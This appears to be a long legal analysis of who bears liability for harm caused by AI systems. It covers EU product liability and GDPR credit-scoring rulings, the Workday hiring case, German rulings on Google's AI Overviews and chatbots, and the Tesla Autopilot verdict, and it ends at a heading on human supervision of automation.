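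Whether 83% is enough depends on the country, because EU law lets member states set the standard of proof as long as the Directive remains effective. A court that asks only what is more likely than not would accept 83%. German courts normally require more, but the 2024 Directive's presumption for typical damage should help her, since a missed crack is what one would expect from a poor inspection system.

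She may also be able to get evidence about her own fork. An expert can run the stored image of the fork through the same version of the software, whereas nobody could vaccinate J.W. again to see what happened. If the system misses the crack in the original image and finds it when the expert brightens the picture, poor handling of dark surfaces is a likely cause. The expert could also try the version released before the latest update. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the expert might enter the same prompt 1,000 times and count the harmful answers.

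These tests work only if someone has kept the image, the settings and the right version of the software. Tools that estimate which parts of an image influenced a result can add to the evidence, but their results are approximate. A language model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence still, because it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Bird & Bird also warns that explaining this technical material to judges is slow and expensive and can expose trade secrets. The firm expects that French courts may rely on circumstantial evidence instead, as they did with vaccines, including when a claimant alleges fault.

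Sometimes there are two proven flaws. For example, the inspection software may handle dark surfaces badly, and the camera may have had a loose lens. The European Law Institute notes that if either flaw could have caused the miss and nobody can tell which did, the result depends on national law, which differs considerably between member states.

A human decision can complicate causation further. Suppose a worker looks at each fork after the system has passed it and approves the cracked one because the screen shows green. The Institute cites a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, which proposes treating people's foreseeable reactions to software, including automation bias, as part of how the software operates. On that view, the worker's misplaced trust would not release the provider from liability. The 2024 Directive does not adopt this principle, so national courts can disagree.

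## Credit scoring: when the supplier of a score makes the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

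The Canadian firm could likewise tell the rejected 58-year-old applicant that the supermarket chain does the hiring. The Court of Justice did not accept this kind of argument in OQ's case.

### How a score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

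Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to SCHUFA if the lender alone had made a decision. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the EU.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. The score significantly affected the applicant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

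The Court was also worried that two companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The lender could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

So a bank cannot take the score outside Article 22 by having a clerk sign each refusal, if the clerk nearly always follows the score. But the judgment did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law, because the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how companies use scores and does not mention how agencies produce them.

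MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders use it. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, while another checks such applicants' payslips and lends to 40% of them. The same score would be a decision at the first bank but probably only information at the second. The agency may not know how each bank uses its scores, so its safest course is to comply with Article 22 for every client.

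### What the agency has to explain

A mobile phone operator refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

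An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the parties could not agree on what would be adequate. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22, requires the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The agency must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

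This kind of explanation could help the 58-year-old applicant a great deal. Suppose the recruitment software gave her 38 points out of 100 and would have given her 71 if her form had shown ten years of shop management. She would see that the shortened form was probably why she didn't get the interview. But the Court did not specify which comparisons a company must make. The company could instead tell her that she would have received 45 points with a recent training certificate, which would be true but of little use to her.

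Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The company therefore no longer decides for itself what stays secret, though the applicant may still never see the formula.

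People can claim the AI Act's right to an explanation only from the deployer, which creates much the same problem as in *SCHUFA*. The right is broader than the *SCHUFA* rule in one respect, because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if the deployer does not rely strongly on that output.

The Act fits credit agencies less well. An agency that runs an AI system itself and sells only the scores is probably both provider and deployer. The bank never operates the system, so it may be neither. Article 86 covers decisions taken by the deployer, so the bank's decision may fall outside it. The article would then apply only if the courts follow *SCHUFA* and treat the score as the agency's own decision.

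### Workday as the employers' agent

In the United States, a similar argument has arisen under employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and has not got any of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

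American employment discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It made no difference that software performed the task. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent when an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

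Like the Court of Justice, Lin worried about a gap. She imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Since the employers would not know, they would not be discriminating intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

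Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Workday argued that its software did not recommend or screen out anyone. Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting applicants. An applicant whose skills the software rated "low" might therefore be able to join if the employer received the rating, and at that stage it did not matter how much weight the employer gave it. This test is easier to meet than the "draws strongly" test, but Lin was deciding only whether to notify potential claimants, and Workday could challenge the group again once there was more evidence.

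Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify further classes. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data earlier in the year, because the court considered it protected by attorney-client privilege, but the company failed to get an early appeal on the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology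 considers only qualifications. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

### Evidence that the customer relied on the software

Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Mobley* sets a percentage above which a supplier becomes responsible. A court would have to look at how customers use the software in practice.

The override rate, the share of cases in which people depart from the software's result, is an obvious first measure. Suppose the chain's recruiters look at 1,000 low-ranked applicants and invite 10. This 1% override rate resembles the "almost all cases" in *SCHUFA*, but the recruiters may have made the same decisions without the software. To find out, an expert could show them 200 randomly chosen low-ranked applications without the ranking. If they would invite 30 of these, or 15%, the ranking is probably preventing about 140 of the 1,000 applicants from getting an interview.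 If they would invite only two, the ranking probably makes little difference.

The time spent on each case also helps show who made the decision, but an average can mislead. A recruiter who handles 300 applications in four hours spends an average of 48 seconds on each. She might spend three minutes on each of the 60 highest-ranked and 15 seconds on each of the other 240. For applicants near the bottom, the software's ranking then largely determines the decision, even if the contract between the two companies requires a human to review every application.

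Default settings show which company arranged this. If the Canadian firm delivers the software with low-ranked applicants hidden in a separate folder, it has encouraged recruiters to ignore them. If the chain switched that feature on and chose the cut-off itself, the chain looks more like the decision-maker. Workday makes a version of this argument, since its customers switch on and configure the disputed features.

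According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also points out that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections. A better test would compare older applicants' interview rates with the feature on and off, but Workday notes that the data the claimants obtained do not include ages. The supermarket chain's applicants would face the same difficulty.

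### Recruitment, insurance and maintenance software

Strong reliance on a score may not be enough to make the Canadian firm responsible under the GDPR. The duties to explain and justify automated decisions fall on "controllers", companies that decide why and how they process personal data. *SCHUFA* concerned two controllers. SCHUFA produces scores for its own business and sells them to many clients. A recruitment software firm is usually a "processor", because it processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf. If the chain runs the software on its own computers, the firm may not process the data at all.

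The firm would be closer to SCHUFA if it kept its own profile of each applicant and sold the resulting scores to several employers. This distinction does not matter in *Mobley*, which relies on the American definition of an employer as including its agents. The EU's 2000 directive on employment discrimination has no equivalent wording, so a European court would need another basis for holding a vendor liable.

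Insurance is a closer parallel. If a data company collects drivers' claims histories and sells risk scores, and an insurer refuses anyone whose score is above a fixed limit, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* would apply almost unchanged. But if the score only raises a premium from €40 to €43 a month, a court might find the effect too small to count as significant.

A supplier treated as the decision-maker may have to pay people harmed by its breaches, because the GDPR, unlike the AI Act, gives them a right to compensation. This right could cover losses that the 2024 Directive does not, such as those from a refused loan. But the applicant would have to show that the breach caused her loss. OQ's score might have been accurate even if SCHUFA had no legal basis for producing it, and a lawful assessment might have led to the same refusal.

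Article 22 is usually irrelevant to maintenance software, because the software's output concerns equipment rather than a person. Suppose a program predicts that a lift's brakes will be safe for another year, the maintenance company skips its inspection, and the brakes fail, injuring a passenger. She can sue the software's developer as a manufacturer under the 2024 Directive without showing that the developer decided anything, but she has to prove that the software was defective. *SCHUFA* does not help her prove this, because a supplier can make a decision using software that has no defect.

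Reliance could still matter to causation. The developer might argue that the maintenance company broke the link between the software and the injury by choosing to skip the inspection. That argument would be hard to sustain if the company had followed the program's predictions 99 times out of 100 and the developer had advertised the program as a way to save on inspections. The same evidence could also show that the maintenance company was careless, so the passenger might have a claim against both. Whether courts will borrow from *SCHUFA* in such a case is untested, since both it and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interpret data protection law.

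## Google's AI Overviews: who answers for generated statements

Unlike a credit score, which harms someone only when a lender acts on it, a false statement about a business can do damage as soon as people read it. Courts therefore have to decide whose statement it is. In Germany this question has arisen over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates and shows above its ordinary results.

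### Two publishers and a scam they had nothing to do with

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), which Google's autocomplete suggests for that name. Google's AI Overview began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps, and ended with advice for customers. A second search six days later produced a similar text that added an allegation about bills for phone calls that never took place.

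The overviews associated the business and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, found that none of the linked pages made this association. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers applied for an interim injunction, and on 28 May the court granted most of it. Google now risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned statements.

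### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

German law distinguishes between someone who directly violates another person's rights and someone who only contributes to the violation. Search engines have so far belonged to the second group. They must act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because the content comes from other people's websites. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its AI Overviews.

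The court first considered the form of the text. Ordinary search results consist of links and short excerpts, whereas the overviews reworded the material, arranged it under new headings and added recommendations.

The court gave most weight to the fact that the overviews contained claims found in none of the sources. This seems the strongest ground, since Google can hardly be passing on a statement nobody else made. The court also relied on Google's control, since Google introduced the system and only Google can influence its algorithms. That reasoning could apply even to a summary that stays close to its sources, so the scope of liability depends heavily on how far later courts extend it.

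Google cited two decisions of the Bundesgerichtshof. The first, from 2018, held that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, because people need search engines to make sense of the internet and the operators have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich court replied that people can manage without AI overviews, since the links already make the information accessible, and that Google can compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The second decision, from 2013, limited liability for autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court found that case different because autocomplete only suggests a question, while an overview gives an answer.

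Like the judges in *SCHUFA* and *Mobley*, the court worried about a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had not made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers would have no adequate remedy against a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The court therefore refused Google the protection that search engines have. It also refused Google the protection for hosts under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That protection shields companies that store other people's content from liability until they learn that the content is illegal.

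The publishers had complained, so the court left open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint. Google's liability for a false overview that nobody has reported is therefore less certain.

### Checking the sources

At the hearing, Google argued that readers know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links to check it. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German press law, a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An overview can also be understood on its own, and these gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

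Checking the links may not help readers much in telling a correct answer from an invented one. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of the overviews it tested were correct, but that for 56% of the correct ones, the linked pages did not support the answer.

Because the factual claims were so damaging, Google also had to show that they were true, and the court did not accept anonymous customer reviews as proof. The court classed some of the other statements as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but gave them less weight than usual because they rested on false facts and came from an algorithm, not from a person who held the view. The publishers lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a particular debt collector, because they had the burden of showing it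 was false and had not done so.

### What the ruling does not decide

The ruling is an interim injunction from a first-instance court, and it concerns reputation only. It orders Google to stop making the statements but not to pay damages. German courts can grant such an injunction even if the defendant is not at fault, while damages generally require at least negligence. To win damages, a publisher that had lost subscribers would have to prove that Google was negligent and that the overview drove them away. Google's slow response to the complaints would be useful evidence of negligence.

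The court did not apply the AI Act either, because the Act gives victims only a right to complain to an authority, in addition to the remedies they already have. It did remark that Google is a provider under the Act's definition. PPC Land considers this notable, but the remark probably made no difference to the outcome, because the court had already attributed the text to Google on other grounds.

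On 12 June, Google said it planned to appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). As of early December, no decision on an appeal appears to have been published. A ruling by the Munich Higher Regional Court would be final, because German law does not allow a further appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof in interim injunction cases.

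### The Berlin decision

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described the same feature differently. A perfume company objected to AI answers that named its brands and listed cheaper imitations, with links to the sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) refused an injunction because Google had not used the trade marks in its own commercial communication, which infringement would have required. The court held that users see the overviews as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to write content of its own. It also found that Google does not steer what the texts contain, which depends on what other people have published.

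The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It questions whether putting search results into natural language should make them the provider's statement, since search engines have long sorted and arranged information automatically. It also fears that broad liability would lead companies to suppress too much. Both concerns are reasonable for summaries that follow their sources, but they are less convincing for the Munich overviews, because sorting web pages cannot produce a connection that appears on none of them. Grünecker also points out that the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content does not treat AI companies as authors of every output. But that code deals with transparency, and one would not expect it to settle who answers for a defamatory sentence.

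SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), from another law firm, argues that the two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because the perfume answers in the Berlin case largely matched the search results and the Munich ones went beyond them. The legal tests also differ, since nobody would think Google sells perfume. This explains the outcomes fairly well, but the courts still disagree about whether influence over the algorithm makes Google responsible for the text. The Munich court held that it does, and the Berlin court held that it does not. An appeal court would have to choose between these views if someone sued over an overview that accurately repeated a single false web page.

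In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno is more confident and sees German courts converging on liability. Besides the Munich decision, he cites a Hamburg decision on a false claim by a chatbot and a Frankfurt decision from September 2025. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted liability for false overviews only in principle and dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Vetrugno does not discuss the Berlin decision, so his account makes the courts seem to agree more than they do.

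### When the company did not build the chatbot

Google both built and runs its system, so the Munich case does not show who would be responsible if the provider and the deployer were different companies. Two chatbot cases come closer to showing this.

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages.

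The correct rule was on another page of the website, but the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another (Business Law Today). This is close to the Munich court's reasoning in the Google case, and perhaps easier to accept, since both parts belonged to the airline. However, *Moffatt* is only a small claims decision from British Columbia, and whoever supplied the chatbot was not a party to the case. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*.

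The Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a similar case on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued a cosmetic medicine company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The company's chatbot had described the doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither of them has, and had given them two specialist titles that do not exist.

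The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had developed, configured and trained it, using only accurate material from the company's website. The court held that the chatbot was simply a technical means for the company to communicate with customers, and that the company had enough control over it. As evidence of that control, the court noted that the company had a new instruction and a word filter added after the complaint, which stopped the false answers.

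That evidence shows that the company could correct an error it knew about, but not that it could have foreseen the error, which would matter if a patient claimed damages for negligence. Here the association asked only for an injunction and €260 in costs. The case is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court (CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)). An appeal may give that court its first chance to consider who is responsible for what a chatbot says.

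DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website. Neither decision depended on the roles defined in the AI Act. The Hamm court asked who was using the chatbot to reach customers. Under the Act, the cosmetic medicine company in that case was a deployer, and probably also the provider, because it had the chatbot developed for its own use.

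### Running another company's model

Suppose a review website licenses a language model from another company and uses it to summarise customers' comments about local plumbers. The summary for one plumber includes a fraud conviction that no customer mentioned.

Under the Munich and Hamm courts' reasoning, the plumber can demand that the website's operator stop publishing the claim. The operator chose the model, displays the summary under its own name and can filter or remove it. It cannot change the model, but the Hamm court did not require that much control.

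The plumber would find it harder to hold the model company liable, as it may never have seen the summary. He could argue that the company contributed to the false statement and must help prevent a repetition once he has told it about the problem. The company could reply that the website is better placed to remove the text. If the same claim appeared in the company's own chatbot, the company would be in much the same position as Google.

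The contract between the website and the model company mostly determines whether the website can recover its costs. Summarising reviews is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act does not require the two companies to agree on technical help. The model company's standard terms may also exclude liability for wrong output, and the website cannot claim under the 2024 Directive because it is a company. The website could therefore have to pay for an error that only the model company can correct at its source.

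### From printed advice to generated answers

Someone injured after following false advice might prefer a strict liability claim. The main obstacle is *KRONE* (C-65/20), which the Court of Justice decided in June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

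The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The wrong advice was not an inherent characteristic of the physical newspaper, and the 1985 Directive did not cover services such as giving advice. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim under national law.

The 2024 Directive covers software but not information. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer, its provider would therefore argue that the answer was information, while an injured user would argue that the software was at fault. The table applies both arguments to the horseradish advice.

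| How the wrong time reaches the reader | Source of the error | Product liability claim |
|---|---|---|
| An e-book contains the misprint | The text | Almost certainly fails |
| A chatbot accurately repeats a newspaper's misprint | Mainly the newspaper | Doubtful, unless safe software should have caught the error |
| Every source gives minutes, but the chatbot's answer gives hours | The software | Reasonable prospects |

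In the last case, the comparison with a newspaper is weak. The Court could separate the newspaper from its content because the same paper and ink could have carried the correct advice. A chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, and an invented answer results from how its software works. If courts treated all output as mere information, the maker of a diagnostic system could also escape liability, because a diagnosis on a screen is information too. Under the Directive's recitals, even a service that supplies live traffic data to a navigation system can count as part of a product.

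A chatbot's answer also reaches the user differently from a newspaper column, which an editor can read before publication and the newspaper can correct for all its readers. A chatbot may give a wrong answer to one person, adapted to the symptoms she has described, and nobody else may ever see it. She has more reason to rely on that answer than on a general column, and is less likely to learn that it was wrong.

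The provider's best reply is that the law would then treat the same sentence differently depending on whether a columnist or a chatbot wrote it. Strict liability might also lead providers to block useful health information. Both objections are serious, but the Directive already limits the risk by requiring the claimant to prove a defect. One wrong answer may not be enough to prove a defect, although a single false statement was enough for the injunction in Munich.

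A provider might also cite the Munich ruling in its defence, arguing that if an answer is the company's own statement, it resembles a newspaper column and *KRONE* should apply. But a court can hold a company responsible for a statement under reputation law and still find that the software behind it was defective. The argument would also be awkward for a provider that denies, in reputation cases, that the text is its own.

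Even a generous reading of the Directive would help few of the people in these cases. The Munich publishers could not claim because they are companies, and Moffatt could not because the only loss was money. The plumber could claim only if the false statement about a conviction made him ill, for instance with medically recognised depression, and he could show that the software was defective. He could then sue the model company as the maker of a defective component, and also the website as manufacturer if it had put its own name on the summary tool.

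## Tesla's Autopilot: dividing fault between maker and driver

Many AI systems act on their own while a person supervises them, so both the maker and the supervisor may contribute to an accident. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and a driver who was reaching for his phone. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the case as the first fatal Autopilot case with a third-party victim.

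### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what happened next.

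On this type of road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator lightly and reached 62 mph (100 km/h), while the car kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck a young couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

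McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Autopilot switched off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 150 feet away.

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he was responsible for it. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. The victims sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

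### The alleged defects

The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot where it was not designed to work. The manual restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could activate it on a two-lane country road with junctions and pedestrians. Tesla could have prevented this through geofencing, which uses the car's location to limit where a function works.

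The claimants also argued that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly. The car checked for hands on the wheel, which reveals little about where the driver is looking. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but only until he shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. One of the claimants' experts thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

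The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles. The parties disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake.

Tesla's marketing played a less direct part. In a company film, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Autopilot safer than human drivers. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the victims had not relied on any of these statements, a requirement that bystanders could rarely meet. However, she considered the marketing relevant to whether an average consumer would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot, even though there was no evidence that McGee had seen the film.

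Bloom also dismissed the claim that the car had a manufacturing defect. The claimants had suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count as one, but they had no evidence that McGee's copy of the software differed from the intended design. The dispute therefore had to be about the design, as with identical copies of a diagnostic system in Germany.

### Tesla's case against the driver

Before the trial, Tesla blamed a distracted driver who was speeding and overriding the car's system, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the driver, McGee, was the sole cause of the crash because he had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds.

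The motion also compared the car with others sold in 2019. More than 70 models had driver assistance, but only one, a Cadillac that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, used geofencing. Only four cars monitored drivers with a camera. Emergency brakes at the time were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. Extending them to objects beside the road could have made cars brake for nonexistent hazards, risking rear-end collisions.

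The argument about braking is fairly strong, because a more sensitive brake could have caused other accidents and the claimants did not identify any 2019 car that would have stopped. The argument about geofencing is weaker. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. Most of the industry had not done so. This shows what was customary, but it does not show that the risk was unknown or the precaution impractical.

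Bloom refused to treat McGee as the only possible cause. Under Florida law, an accident can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially. A jury could find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent and that he would probably have paid more attention without it. The claimants did not have to prove that he would certainly have left his phone on the floor if Autopilot had been unavailable.

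### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It set compensation at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and the rest for the death of Benavides Leon. Tesla owed only its share, $42.57 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. *Benavides v. Tesla* on the website CarComplaints reports the total as $242.57 million. Some headlines, including those on Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, give $329 million because they include McGee's share. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

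Punitive damages against a carmaker in Florida require a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025, a state appeal court had refused to allow such a claim over Autopilot, finding that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because she had a fuller record, including evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted the system.

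Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The case is now before a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), which cites Electrek. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. As of early December, the court does not appear to have published a decision. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance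 systems stalled in committee in March.

Other cases may set few precedents, because Tesla often settles. In September it settled a lawsuit over another death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### The same crash under the 2024 Directive

Suppose the crash had happened in the EU with a car first sold after 8 December 2026, and a court found that Autopilot was defective and had helped cause it. Under the rule of joint liability, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation, whatever McGee's share of the fault. The table applies this rule to the Florida jury's figures.

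| | Florida | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation Tesla owes the victims | $42.57 million | $129 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None |
| Total Tesla owes | $242.57 million | $129 million |
| Amount Tesla could seek from McGee | None | $86.43 million, if national law follows the jury's percentages |
| Tesla's final cost if McGee pays that amount | $242.57 million | $42.57 million |
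| Tesla's final cost if McGee pays nothing | $242.57 million | $129 million |

The two systems differ mainly in who bears the risk that the driver cannot pay. In Florida the victims bear it, so if McGee had no money or insurance, they would lose two thirds of their compensation although they had done nothing wrong. Under the Directive the carmaker bears it, so a company that contributed only 5% to an accident may have to pay all the compensation. That may seem harsh, but the company pays only if its product was defective, and a bystander has no say in which car the driver buys or how it is driven.

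The driver's conduct can still matter a great deal under joint liability. Tesla could argue that the car was safe enough, or that McGee would have crashed in any car. In another case, a crash in Katy, Texas, killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, and her family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had pressed his by no more than 20%, and the car was still steering. A rule about sharing liability would not help the Texas family if they cannot link a defect to the crash.

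The result would also differ if McGee had been the one injured, because a victim's own fault can reduce compensation. If a European court applied the jury's percentages, a driver with losses of €300,000 would receive €99,000.

The sums would be far lower in Europe. Tesla describes the Florida compensation as purely non-economic, meaning it was for harm such as pain and grief. The Directive leaves compensation for such harm to national law, and German courts use about €10,000 as a guide for a close relative's grief. Punitive damages, which made up more than four fifths of what Tesla owed in Florida, would also be absent. A carmaker that sold millions of cars might find it cheaper to pay European victims than to change the design, though it would also have to consider recalls and fines.

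The victims would often claim first from the driver's insurer, because EU law requires cars to have liability insurance. The insurer could then seek a contribution from Tesla. That might lead to more claims against carmakers, since insurers can afford to have experts examine the software.

Those experts would need the car's data. In the Florida case, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and expert witness for the claimants, said on a podcast that Tesla had deleted data showing what the car had detected, and that a forensic specialist had recovered it. Tesla replies that the court found no bad faith and no harm to the claimants' case. A claimant relying on the Directive's presumption for undisclosed evidence would not have to prove bad faith.

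### How well people supervise automation

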